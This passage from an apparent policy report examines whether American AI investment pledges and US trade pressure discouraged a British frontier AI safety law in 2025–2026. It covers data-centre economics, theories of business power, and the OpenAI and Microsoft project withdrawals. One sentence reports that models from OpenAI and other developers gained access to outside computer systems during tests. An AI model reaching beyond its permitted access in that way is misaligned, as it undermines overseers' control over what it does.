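The next deduction is for imports. Chips can make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and manufacturers in Asia make nearly all of the advanced ones. A chip that Microsoft buys from abroad for Loughton counts as British investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import when they calculate GDP. If half of the £7 billion goes on imported chips, £3.5 billion a year is left as activity in Britain, or about 0.12% of GDP. The figure would be 0.16% if the imported share were a third, and 0.08% if it were two-thirds.

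This estimate is generous because it treats all of Google's and Salesforce's money as capital spending and assumes that the companies would otherwise have spent none of it in Britain. The effect on growth is also temporary. When construction begins, GDP rises about 0.12% above what it would have been. Spending the same amount the following year maintains that gain but adds no further growth, and the gain disappears when construction stops.

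The calculation leaves out knock-on effects, such as local suppliers hiring staff, and income from the data centres once they open. That income is still small. In December 2025 Narayan told MPs that techUK estimates data centres contribute £4.7 billion a year (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres*, 2025). That is about 0.16% of GDP for the whole industry. The true figure is uncertain because official statistics do not count data centres as a separate industry and techUK had to average the results of studies from several countries.

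### Growth from using AI

Most of the growth that ministers hope for would come from people using AI to get more done in each hour of work. A law firm might review contracts faster, or a hospital might read scans with fewer staff. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has estimated that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade in countries such as Britain. The IMF figure that ministers quoted in January 2025 is above the top of that range.

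If people worked the same number of hours, the OECD range would mean between £12 billion and £39 billion of extra output in the first year. These gains would accumulate, unlike the boost from construction, so after four years the British economy would be between £48 billion and £160 billion a year larger than without AI. Building the data centres would add perhaps £3.5 billion a year. The OECD's projection depends on how widely businesses adopt AI, and it predates the much more capable models of 2026.

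Ministers connect the two kinds of growth. In April 2026, Baroness Lloyd answered a question about the regional effects of AI data centres by arguing that data centres raise productivity across the economy because they make AI and cloud computing possible (Parallel Parliament, *Data Centres*, 2026). This is true of data centres in general, but they don't have to be in Britain, since a British company can use a model that runs in Ireland or Virginia. A British location matters more for sensitive public data and security of supply than for most office work.

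### Which kind of growth a frontier law could endanger

The testing duty that Kyle proposed in 2024 would apply to a model wherever its developer's data centres are. Google could not avoid it by cancelling its data centre in Hertfordshire, because it would still want to sell its models to British customers. A company might still cancel an investment as a protest or to gain leverage.

Many of the companies on the list would have had no duties under the law. CoreWeave and AI Pathfinder provide computing capacity, and BlackRock finances buildings. Google and OpenAI develop frontier models, so the law would clearly have covered them. Microsoft also develops models, partly in London, but its coverage would have depended on the legal definition of frontier AI. Google accounts for 16% of the £31 billion, and Google and Microsoft together for 86%, so regulated companies' share of the money would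 have depended heavily on that definition. The computing providers would still have had an indirect interest in the law, since frontier developers are among their customers.

Data centre developers have more immediate worries. Clark and colleagues cite the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, which found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. Microsoft did mention regulation when it said that it could invest on this scale thanks "in no small measure" to the government's work on planning, electricity and "a more stable and open regulatory environment". That last phrase is too vague to count as an objection to testing, and in the same announcement Microsoft argues that people need confidence that companies are developing AI responsibly.

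A frontier law could do more economic harm by slowing the use of AI, if it made developers release models in Britain later or not at all. If it delayed every productivity gain in the OECD's range by three months, national output would be £3 billion to £10 billion a year lower for as long as the lag lasted, possibly a greater loss than that of all the construction. That is close to a worst case, because British businesses would keep using the models they already had, and a developer that gave testers access during its own checks might lose no time.

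The law could also encourage people to use AI by making it more trustworthy. In its January 2026 report, the government called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth".

A three-month delay would be hard to detect in the productivity statistics, but everybody would notice if Microsoft abandoned Loughton. The pledges therefore gave the companies political weight beyond their share of GDP, provided that ministers believed the companies might leave.

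### New pledges and public spending in 2026

Companies made more pledges in 2026. On the first morning of London Tech Week in June, the American chip designer AMD committed up to £2 billion over five years, or at most £400 million a year, partly for computing projects with Cambridge and Imperial College and partly to buy stakes in British start-ups. The cloud company Nebius pledged about £1.7 billion for three installations of Nvidia chips, according to Dina's *AMD, Nebius and Starmer pour billions into UK AI at LTW* (2026). Together the two pledges come to about an eighth of the £31 billion. Starmer added £400 million of public money to buy specialist AI chips. In August, the Cabinet Office announced further investment in the Scottish zone, where the computer maker Dell was setting up a base, in *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026).

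By October the government was putting more emphasis on independence from foreign suppliers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out Budget measures from John Healey, who had become chancellor. AISI was to get an additional £120 million, and a fund that invests in British AI companies was to get another £60 million. The plan also included £165 million to protect against biological threats, £70 million for a centre to look for weaknesses in computer systems, and £60 million for other cyber defences. Narayan, now AI minister, said that Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

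These sums could replace only a small part of the American pledges, because they are in the hundreds of millions and the pledges are in the tens of billions. One of the government's sums also created a new tie to American developers. The Treasury is spending £100 million on a biosecurity laboratory in the plan, which is to receive up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that a frontier law would regulate. The extra money for AISI allows it to test more models but gives it no new power to demand access to them.

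### What companies have built

The government has not published an audit comparing the £31 billion in pledges with the money spent. According to The Next Web (2026), the government adds up pledges when companies announce them and does not verify them afterwards. OpenAI and Microsoft have since withdrawn from some of what they announced. A smaller project by Nscale, BT and Nvidia was going ahead in July 2026, with up to 14 megawatts of capacity at three existing BT sites.

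Progress in the Growth Zones has been slow. In January 2026, City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* reported that ground preparation had begun in only one of the four zones it counted, and that developers routinely waited eight to ten years for a grid connection, particularly around London. In July, Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) summarised a *Guardian* investigation that found the developers of a huge site in rural Scotland had misrepresented their plans for powering it. Healey's Budget promised faster electricity connections for data centres, but Koopman (2026) reported in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* that projects were also stuck in the planning system.

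The government has tried to speed up data centre projects with a voluntary Data Centre Covenant, which it published that October amid growing local opposition. Developers that meet its tests on environmental standards and local benefits can get help connecting to the grid sooner, and the most important projects may use gas turbines or other on-site power while they wait. The government estimates that Britain will need about 6,000 megawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, three times what it has. Because so many projects lack power or permission, a company that cancels one can usually give a commercial reason, whatever it thinks of British AI policy.

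## Fear of losing investment as a reason not to legislate

A government that depends on private investment may avoid rules that investors dislike, even if no investor asks it to. If the £31 billion of pledges made a British frontier AI law harder to pass, fear of losing investment is the simplest explanation, because it requires neither a clause in the Technology Prosperity Deal nor a threat. It is hard to prove, since a minister who drops a bill for fear of losing a data centre has little reason to admit it. But two of the best-known projects lost their American customers in 2026, and the circumstances give some idea of whether AI safety rules contributed.

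### The theory of business power

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known version of the argument. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he described a "privileged position of business", in which voters hold politicians responsible for jobs and growth, but company managers decide whether to hire and build. His 1982 essay "The Market as Prison" added that the penalty for an unwelcome rule is automatic. If a rule makes a factory less profitable, its owner may build a smaller one, or none, for purely commercial reasons. The town loses the jobs, and its voters blame the government. Politicians who foresee this don't pass the rule, so the company gets what it wants without lobbying. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* used Lindblom's idea to explain how the social democratic government of Brandenburg, in Germany, dealt with Elon Musk over Tesla's factory there.

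Critics objected that Lindblom treated business as a single bloc, when companies often want opposite things from government. Later researchers have mostly asked when business's power over government works. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke (2014) compared the bank rescues of 2008 and found that one large British bank could defeat the government's plan to put new capital into the whole industry because the bank earned most of its revenue abroad. Large American banks had to accept a similar plan because their future income depended on the American market. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also earn most of their revenue outside Britain, which puts them in a strong position with the British government.

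Politicians' beliefs about whether a company will leave can matter as much as its ability to do so. In 2010 the Australian government proposed a heavy tax on mining profits, and mining companies ran an advertising campaign warning that it would drive away investment. The government settled for a much weaker tax, although iron ore deposits cannot be moved to another country. Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor (2014) used the case to argue that business power depends partly on how seriously politicians take the threat.

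The argument applies to a British frontier law only if the government needs the companies' money, the companies could spend it in another country instead, and the law would affect their decision, or ministers at least believe it would. Britain's need is more political than economic, because the pledges would add little to GDP. The companies can build elsewhere, at least until construction starts. Whether a testing law would lead them to do so is much less clear, because cancelling a data centre would not exempt their models from the law.

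### Regulatory chill

Regulatory chill occurs when a government holds back from making a rule because it fears how investors or another state will react. Most research on it concerns investment treaties, which let a foreign company claim compensation from a state before an international tribunal. Kyla Tienhaara, who studies such disputes, has written about Indonesia, which exempted several mining companies from a ban on open-pit mining in protected forests after companies threatened to bring claims.

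Other cases are less clear. When Australia required plain packaging for cigarettes, the tobacco company Philip Morris brought a treaty claim against it. New Zealand's government announced a similar law but delayed it to see how the legal challenges to Australia's turned out. Britain and Ireland passed theirs in 2015, before the tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim in December. Christine Côté, in a 2014 doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, looked for a wider effect of such threats on health, safety and environmental regulation and found little evidence of one.

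Part of the disagreement arises because rules that governments never made are hard to study. Researchers have no text or vote to examine, and officials rarely admit that fear stopped them from legislating. The British case is easier than most in one respect, because ministers had publicly promised a frontier AI law, so the delay is visible, though the reasons for it are unclear.

The treaty studies probably overstate the risk for a British frontier law. Britain and the United States have no treaty that would let an American AI developer bring such a claim, so ministers would only have to fear losing the investment and the favourable publicity that came with it, not paying damages.

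### A worked example of the economic and political cost

As an invented example, suppose an American company plans to spend £10 billion on British data centres, and there is a 30% chance it will cancel because of electricity prices, grid delays or trouble raising money. Suppose also that a frontier AI law would raise the chance of cancellation to 35%.

The law raises the expected loss of investment from £3 billion (30% of £10 billion) to £3.5 billion, so its expected cost is £0.5 billion.

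The cost to the country would be smaller, because much of the money would go on imported chips, and the builders and engineers could find other work. If Britain gained 20p for every pound the company spent, the law would cost the country £100 million. The law would be worth passing if it reduced the chance of an accident or attack costing £100 billion by a tenth of a percentage point.

A minister might see it differently. If the law passes and the company then cancels, there is only a one in seven chance that the law was responsible, since the risk of cancellation is 30% without the law and 35% with it. But nobody outside the company can tell, and the opposition can blame the law for the loss of the whole £10 billion. The minister therefore faces a 35% chance of being blamed for that loss, or £3.5 billion in expected terms, although the law reduces expected investment by only £0.5 billion.

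The gap grows as projects become less reliable. If the chance of cancellation were 60% without the law and 65% with it, the law would still cost £0.5 billion in expected investment, but the minister could expect to be blamed for losing £6.5 billion. Britain's slow grid connections and planning disputes could therefore make a safety law politically riskier without increasing its expected cost. However, ministers would have a good defence if they could show that a cancelled project had no power supply.

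The company may prefer blaming the law to telling shareholders that it overestimated demand, and its complaints may win concessions. The law's benefits are hard to see because the attacks it prevents do not make the news. A government can reduce the risk of being blamed by getting companies to endorse a law before it passes, since a company that has publicly supported a duty will find it harder to blame that duty later.

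### OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK

OpenAI announced on 9 April 2026 that it was pausing Stargate UK, the project with Nscale and Nvidia to run its models in British data centres. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it was still exploring the project and would go ahead under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy".

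OpenAI had not promised much. Under the original announcement it would "explore offtake", meaning it would consider renting up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026 and possibly 31,000 later. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no construction or planning application for new data centre capacity at Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named. The existing data centres there have a capacity of about 35 megawatts.

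OpenAI did not specify which regulation it meant, but press reports linked the remark to copyright. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK as energy costs and copyright rules block the* (2026) gave industrial electricity prices and copyright rules as the two obstacles. OpenAI probably did not mean a frontier safety law, because no such bill was before Parliament and none seemed to be coming. Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer who had introduced his own AI bill, complained at the time that the government did not intend to include one in the King's Speech that May.

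Even copyright is a doubtful explanation. British law restricts the copying of protected works to train a model, but Stargate UK was meant for running models that OpenAI had already trained. A developer that trains abroad avoids most of the copyright risk. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the picture agency Getty Images had to abandon the training claim in its lawsuit against the British company Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain.

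Others suspected money was the main reason. Bloomberg linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to rein in its spending plans before selling shares to the public. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, told Computer Weekly that the concerns about energy and copyright were real but "unlikely to be the whole story". He also thought OpenAI might be pressing ministers for clearer support. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called it "laughable" to blame regulation, since developers faced similar copyright issues in the rest of Europe.

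The political reaction was much like the one in the invented example. Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow science minister, seized on OpenAI's mention of energy costs and "regulatory uncertainty", saying that "it tells you everything about the direction of travel" (The National, 2026). He accused Labour of courting big technology companies for headlines while neglecting British start-ups. DSIT replied only that it was still working with OpenAI and others. eWeek's headline, *OpenAI’s Stargate Pause Puts 5,000 UK Jobs, AI Growth Plans at Risk*, used the government's jobs figure for the entire North East growth zone, which also includes Blackstone's much larger campus at Blyth.

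Ministers faced criticism over regulation even though they had passed no AI safety law. If a testing bill had been going through Parliament that April, opponents could probably have used OpenAI's one vague word to blame the bill.

### Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton

A delay in grid power is a simpler explanation for Microsoft's departure from Loughton. Nscale owned the site in Essex and was to build a data centre there, with Microsoft as its main customer. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) put the value of the project at £2 billion. The data centre was due to open in early 2027 with 23,040 Nvidia chips and 50 megawatts of computing capacity, which could later grow to 90. Grid officials then told Nscale that they did not expect to supply the site with power until the 2030s.

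The Telegraph reported on 18 October 2026 that Microsoft had pulled out. Microsoft at first declined to comment, and Reuters gave no reason, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). A spokesperson later said, "This decision relates to a single site" (Patrizio, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, 2026). Microsoft did not blame the grid in that statement, but Nscale described "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue", and a customer that needs computing capacity in 2027 has an obvious reason not to wait until the next decade.

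A frontier AI law would have made no difference to the power supply at Loughton. Neither Microsoft nor Nscale mentioned AI regulation, and both said their partnership would continue. Nscale was looking for other sources of power for the site and other places to expand in Britain. Loughton was the most prominent part of Microsoft's £22 billion pledge, and Microsoft gave no sign of abandoning the rest.

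Computing providers have an indirect interest in a frontier law, and Nscale's is especially strong. Patrizio reported that Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the value of its contracts, so it has good reason to lobby on their behalf against any law that might lead them to reduce their business in Britain.

The two cases suggest that electricity was a more immediate problem for investors than safety legislation. A government worried about losing data centres would have gained more from improving the grid than from dropping a testing bill. Two cases cannot rule out that some company would leave over a safety law, especially since Britain had not passed one.

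### Copyright

Copyright is a better test of ministers' willingness to displease AI companies, because the companies said openly what they wanted and linked it to investment. In *Our response to the UK’s copyright consultation*, OpenAI argued that British rules should make the country competitive with "other jurisdictions that also are vying for AI investment", and presented this as the way for Britain to become the AI capital of Europe.

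The government had originally favoured an exception that would let developers train models on copyright works unless the owners objected. Musicians, writers and publishers, including Elton John and Dua Lipa, campaigned against it. In late March 2026 the government adopted what Computer Weekly called a holding position, which left developers without the open access to copyright works they had wanted. OpenAI paused Stargate UK about two weeks later.

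By then the Technology Prosperity Deal was six months old, and ministers had strong reasons to keep the investors happy, but they still refused the AI companies' request. The companies faced opposition from another large industry with its own jobs and exports, and from some of the most famous people in the country. This result fits the argument of Culpepper's earlier book, *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), that business does best on technical questions that voters ignore and loses much of its advantage once the public starts to pay attention.

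The copyright decision, however, is weaker evidence about a frontier law than it first appears, because ministers left an old rule in place rather than imposing a new one on AI companies. Lord Holmes accused them of "ducking" the question and leaving everyone in limbo. They did much the same with frontier safety, where inaction happened to suit developers. Both outcomes fit a government that avoids difficult legislation regardless of who benefits.

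Copyright later became an argument against a frontier bill. At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, said that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. He added that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people), and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese quoted John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the position. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but training with a licence is lawful and infringement is unlikely to be a crime. Narayan's argument also had little bearing on pre-release testing, which would apply to models trained in America.

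### Competition rules for Microsoft

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition law, was willing to challenge Microsoft, the largest investor on the government's list. On 16 October 2026 it proposed giving the company "strategic market status" in business software, a legal designation that would let the CMA set rules for how Microsoft treats customers and competitors. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products concerned (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*).

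The CMA was concerned that customers find it hard to switch suppliers. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the regulator was also looking at whether Microsoft's product bundles disadvantage its competitors, including those that make alternatives to its AI assistant, Copilot. In October 2025, within five weeks of the deal being signed, the CMA had already given strategic market status in other markets to Apple and to Google, which had just pledged £5 billion.

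The Telegraph published its report about Loughton two days after the proposal on Microsoft. No report connected the two events, and the missing power supply is enough to explain what happened at Loughton without retaliation.

The CMA case shows that an American company's pledge did not protect it from British regulation. It is weaker evidence of what ministers would do, because the CMA makes these decisions independently under an existing law, whereas ministers would have to introduce a frontier bill and defend it in Parliament. Ministers have also tried to influence the CMA's priorities. In January 2025, while pressing regulators to do more for growth, they replaced its chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. The outcome for Microsoft is still open, and the CMA has until 13 February 2027 to decide, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

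### Developers that asked for regulation

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that a frontier law would regulate, have said they favour the rule, whereas the theory assumes that investors dislike it.

OpenAI voiced support for a British AI law before the deal. Brittany Smith, its head of UK policy, told a Labour conference audience in September 2024 that "we're in favour of legislation", including laws that would encourage safety practices. UKTN's *OpenAI ‘in favour’ of UK AI legislation, policy chief says* (2024) described this as an attempt to build good relations with the new government.

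Two years later the company made a much more prominent appeal, but to the United States Congress. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer on 9 September, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. In October, at a session in Parliament, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic urged British lawmakers to regulate AI, according to *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), a short Ukrainian summary of a Wired report. The summary does not specify what rules they asked for.

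OpenAI had several possible motives for the American appeal. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and other developers had recently gained access to outside computer systems during tests, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI might have wanted to reassure investors and replace a growing number of state laws with one national standard. It might also have believed that voluntary promises were no longer enough.

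Regulation can also help an established company against its competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that well-resourced frontier developers already did everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would cost OpenAI little, while a smaller rival might have to hire staff to comply. OpenAI originally opposed California's frontier AI law, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought preventing harm might be only part of OpenAI's intention.

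The advantage over smaller rivals would be modest under the narrow British bill that Kyle described, because the bill would apply only to a handful of large companies. OpenAI's motives also matter less here than what it asked Congress for, which included safety evaluations that a model would have to pass before release. Having asked for such a duty at home, OpenAI cannot easily claim that a British version would drive it out of Britain. It could still object to repeating the same tests for a second government, or to a British official having the power to stop an American release.

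A bigger limitation is that OpenAI and Anthropic had little British investment to withdraw. Anthropic was not on the government's list, and OpenAI gave no sum for Stargate UK. Their public appeals do not show how Microsoft and Google, which accounted for most of the £31 billion, would respond to a British law.

Some supporters of a law argue that it would attract investment. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* reports the conclusion of a group of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that a clear bill would help innovation and growth by giving developers predictable rules. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie made a related case to Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister. Britain leaves AI to many separate regulators, and each may write its own rules for the same problem. If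 a model is too easy to trick into ignoring its safeguards, one regulator could require the developer to fix it, and the businesses that use the model would have less to do.

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew a similar conclusion. They argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. They also suggested that Britain could earn money by exporting its expertise in checking AI systems. These arguments are reasonable but rest on predictions. No large investor had publicly promised to build in Britain because of a frontier law, so a minister had no new project to weigh against the possible loss of an earlier one.

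### Memoranda and private meetings

Companies can also influence policy by working with the government. In 2025 ministers signed separate, legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Anthropic memorandum, signed in February, was mainly about using its models in public services. OpenAI's followed in July and covered similar uses, along with security research and British-controlled AI capacity. Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI also said it would expand its British staff, then about 100 people, and described Stargate UK as based on this memorandum. Google DeepMind's agreement came in December, after the deal, and included an automated science laboratory and more joint research with AISI.

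The memoranda contain no promise to avoid legislation, but they may have discouraged it indirectly. DSIT was responsible for the frontier bill while also trying to bring the same companies' models into public services, attract their data centres and keep their voluntary cooperation with AISI. A dispute over the bill could have made all of that harder. Officials who worked with the companies every week would also have heard their objections more often than the arguments of outside critics. But regular contact also teaches officials how developers test their models, which they would need to know to write a workable law.

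These relationships appear to predate the deal. The government signed a memorandum with Anthropic ten days before The Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the bill, and one with OpenAI two months before the deal. Both memoranda and the later state visit pledges came from the same effort to court AI companies.

If a company privately threatened to withdraw investment, the public record might not show it. Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but usually describe the subject in a few words. An entry such as "to discuss AI policy" would not show whether a company had warned against compulsory testing or offered to accept it. Britain's statutory register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so policy staff employed by OpenAI or Google do not need to register.

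### The reasons ministers gave

The best evidence that ministers feared losing investment comes from before the deal. Labour sources told The Guardian in February 2025 that the government did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), published two months before the signing, described a government with the competing aims of using AI to produce growth and better public services and reducing its risks.

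After the deal, ministers publicly gave reasons other than fear of losing investment. Narayan relied on copyright law. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law, saying the country might lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Attracting investment is part of a business secretary's job, so he would have been a natural person to mention the pledges if they had been the government's main concern.

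He may still have been concerned about investment. A minister can more easily defend caution as a matter of national security than admit that a company's spending plans influence what Parliament may consider. By December 2026 the investment argument had also become less convincing, because OpenAI had paused its project and Microsoft had left Loughton even though Britain had no frontier AI law.

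## American trade pressure and the suspension of the deal

A company that dislikes a British law can withdraw only its own money, but the United States can put tariffs on British cars or steel, or stop cooperating on research, until Britain changes an unrelated law. The US government used this tactic, which trade negotiators call linkage, in December 2025, when it suspended work on the Technology Prosperity Deal less than three months after signing it. In 2026 Trump threatened much larger penalties over a British tax on technology companies.

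Linkage puts the cost of a rule on people the rule does not otherwise affect. A Scottish distillery pays no digital tax and develops no AI models, but a tariff in retaliation for British technology policy would reduce its American sales, so it would have good reason to ask ministers to give way. Linkage works only if the government under pressure believes that the penalty is coming and that a concession would prevent it.

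### American objections before the deal

The dispute over British technology rules is older than the deal. During Trump's first term, the United States investigated eleven countries' digital services taxes and threatened tariffs on selected products over seven of them, according to Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy. In February 2025 Trump issued a memorandum that covered regulations as well as taxes. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes it as a warning that the United States would investigate measures that "discriminate" against American companies and respond with tariffs. A frontier AI law could fit that description even without mentioning nationality, because nearly every developer it applied to would be American-owned.

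Britain's 2% Digital Services Tax also excludes most British firms. A company pays it only if its revenue from the taxed services exceeds £500 million worldwide and £25 million from British users. ITPro reported that the tax raises about £800 million a year. Parliament passed it in 2020 as a stopgap until countries agreed on a common way to tax digital companies, but they never did. When ministers considered dropping it in spring 2025 in return for lower tariffs, Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025) warned that this could undermine wider attempts to regulate large technology companies.

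The other main grievance is the Online Safety Act. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has been able to enforce the act's rules on illegal content since March 2025. The act applies to foreign services with British users, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. American critics object to a British regulator telling American companies what speech to remove. Kirkwood thinks online safety rules may be even more contentious in Washington than the tax.

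Both measures survived the negotiations that led to the Economic Prosperity Deal in May 2025. Trump's advisers had called the tax a "very big deal", according to *The EU must keep digital policy off the table* (2025), by the Centre for European Reform (CER), a think tank. CER found that Britain had softened criticism of the Online Safety Act by presenting it as a tool against paedophiles, terrorists and other criminals, although the act is in many ways more onerous than its EU equivalent. CER also thought the delay to Britain's AI law was only temporary. So two months before the Technology Prosperity Deal, an informed observer could believe that Britain was resisting American pressure on AI as well as on tax and online safety.

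On 25 August 2025, Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries that had digital taxes and similar rules. NDTV reported that he had met Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, the previous week, and that Zuckerberg had raised digital taxes. A company with no large British project to cancel could still press Britain by asking the American government to act. The chip threat also mattered to Britain's growth plan, because the data centres ministers were about to announce would need tens of thousands of American chips. Trump signed the deal three weeks later, with Britain's digital tax and the Online Safety Act still in force.

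### The suspension of December 2025

In her November Budget, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, reaffirmed the Digital Services Tax. A few weeks later, Washington told British officials that it was pausing the deal. City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* linked the two events, but it is doubtful that the Budget was the only trigger, because Washington was still willing to make agreements with Britain after it. On 1 December, the two governments announced an agreement in principle on medicines, under which British pharmaceuticals would escape American tariffs.

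The pause appears to have begun in the second week of December, when Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, was in Washington for trade talks. The *New York Times* then reported it, citing people familiar with the decision. PYMNTS's *US Hits Pause on Implementing UK Trade Deal* (2025) summarises the complaints in that report: Britain had been slow to lower trade barriers, and the two sides disagreed about digital regulation and food safety. The tax and the online safety rules caused particular frustration. The *Financial Times* put more weight on British rules for food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

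The public American explanation was much shorter. On 16 December Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, cited Section III of the memorandum, which ties the technology deal to progress on the Economic Prosperity Deal. He said he hoped to resume work "once the UK has made substantial progress in implementing its commitments". He did not mention the tax, the Online Safety Act or any other British law. His wording required progress only from Britain, although the memorandum does not assign the work to either country.

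The British prime minister's office told the BBC that it was in "active conversations with US counterparts at all levels", ITPro reported. A spokesperson said the next day that Kyle and the Americans had celebrated the medicines agreement and would negotiate further in 2026. These statements don't contradict Kratsios, since trade talks can continue while technology cooperation stops, but they left out the condition he set.

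The two governments also seem to have understood the Economic Prosperity Deal differently. Duncan Edwards, who runs BritishAmerican Business, told MPs in February 2026 that its first part, on tariffs and quotas, was clear and in force (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). The second part consisted of broad principles on subjects such as regulation, digital trade and economic security. American negotiators read those principles as a promise of major change, while the British had "red lines" that they had never put in the published text. Edwards said the suspension was largely due to American frustration over the second part.

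PYMNTS reported that Britain had not increased imports of American farm products as promised. But TechInformed noted that the agreement's general terms created a duty-free quota of 13,000 tonnes for American beef and affirmed that imported food must meet the importing country's standards. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said in February that the farm quotas were in place and active, and Edwards agreed. Britain could therefore say it had done what the text required, but American officials could still complain that British food standards kept out many American farmers' products.

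### The dispute over technical standards

At the same hearing, Scott Steedman, director general of standards at BSI, Britain's national standards body, described "aggressive demands" from the United States over the definition of an international standard. BSI generally adopts standards that national bodies have agreed through organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization, where each country has one vote, and it withdraws any British standard that conflicts with them. In the United States, private organisations write competing standards, and public authorities make some of them compulsory by citing them in law.

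American negotiators wanted standards from those private organisations to count as international too, and in May 2025 Britain agreed to discuss this. Steedman feared that if Britain accepted the change, American organisations could demand that British regulators accept their standards alongside or in place of the existing ones. He also feared that regulators would lose control over which standards supported their rules, and that trade with the rest of Europe would suffer. BSI manages the present system and has an interest in keeping it. Steedman's warning that Britain could be "expelled from the international system" describes an extreme outcome.

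Steedman's more modest point about regulators could matter for frontier AI, though he did not discuss AI testing and the negotiators may never have had it in mind. A law on pre-release testing would need technical standards for adequate tests. If Britain had to recognise standards written by an American industry body, a developer could argue that meeting them was enough. A trade concession on standards could therefore weaken a frontier AI law even if the concession did not mention AI.

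### What stopped and what continued

The suspension mainly affected cooperation between ministers. Edwards told the committee that work on new nuclear reactors was moving forward in the meantime. A member of the Lords asked how the suspension had affected joint work on AI. Answering for DSIT in January 2026, Baroness Lloyd cited quantum research and a fusion company's joint venture with the UK Atomic Energy Authority, but gave no example from AI (Parallel Parliament). The partnership between the two governments' AI testing institutes was based on their separate 2024 agreement, so it could continue without the memorandum.

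The companies did not need the deal either. PYMNTS wrote in December that it was unclear whether the pause would affect their plans, but two months later Edwards saw "no reason to doubt the good faith" of the September commitments and said that some were already under way. He named planning, grid connections and energy prices as the difficulties. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew from projects later in 2026, but neither cited the suspension.

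A British law that annoyed Washington could therefore have cost the country the deal without costing it the data centres.

The suspension also postponed the negotiations in which Washington could have pressed Britain on AI rules. Edwards said that the deal offered sensible ideas without detail on several subjects, including AI regulation, and that follow-on talks were supposed to supply the detail. In those talks, American negotiators could have asked what "pro-innovation" required of a British frontier AI law. They gave up that opportunity for at least several months to gain leverage over food, tax and standards.

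Responding to the suspension, Matthew Sinclair of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, told ITPro that Britain should remove barriers such as taxes that single out American multinationals. He also criticised "regulators wielding unprecedented powers" without safeguards for companies, a complaint that could also apply to a future AI regulator. Tim Bierley of the campaign group Global Justice Now argued against British concessions, saying each one would encourage further demands.

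Bierley had some evidence for this. On 17 January 2026 Trump threatened Britain with a 10% tariff, rising to 25%, unless he obtained Greenland. The threat had nothing to do with technology, and it came after Britain had agreed to the tariff framework and paid for the medicines agreement with extra National Health Service spending. It had passed by the time of the February hearing, but a steel company executive told MPs that customers were still nervous. However, the extra health spending did secure three years without tariffs on medicines, Britain's largest goods export to the United States.

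### A partial revival

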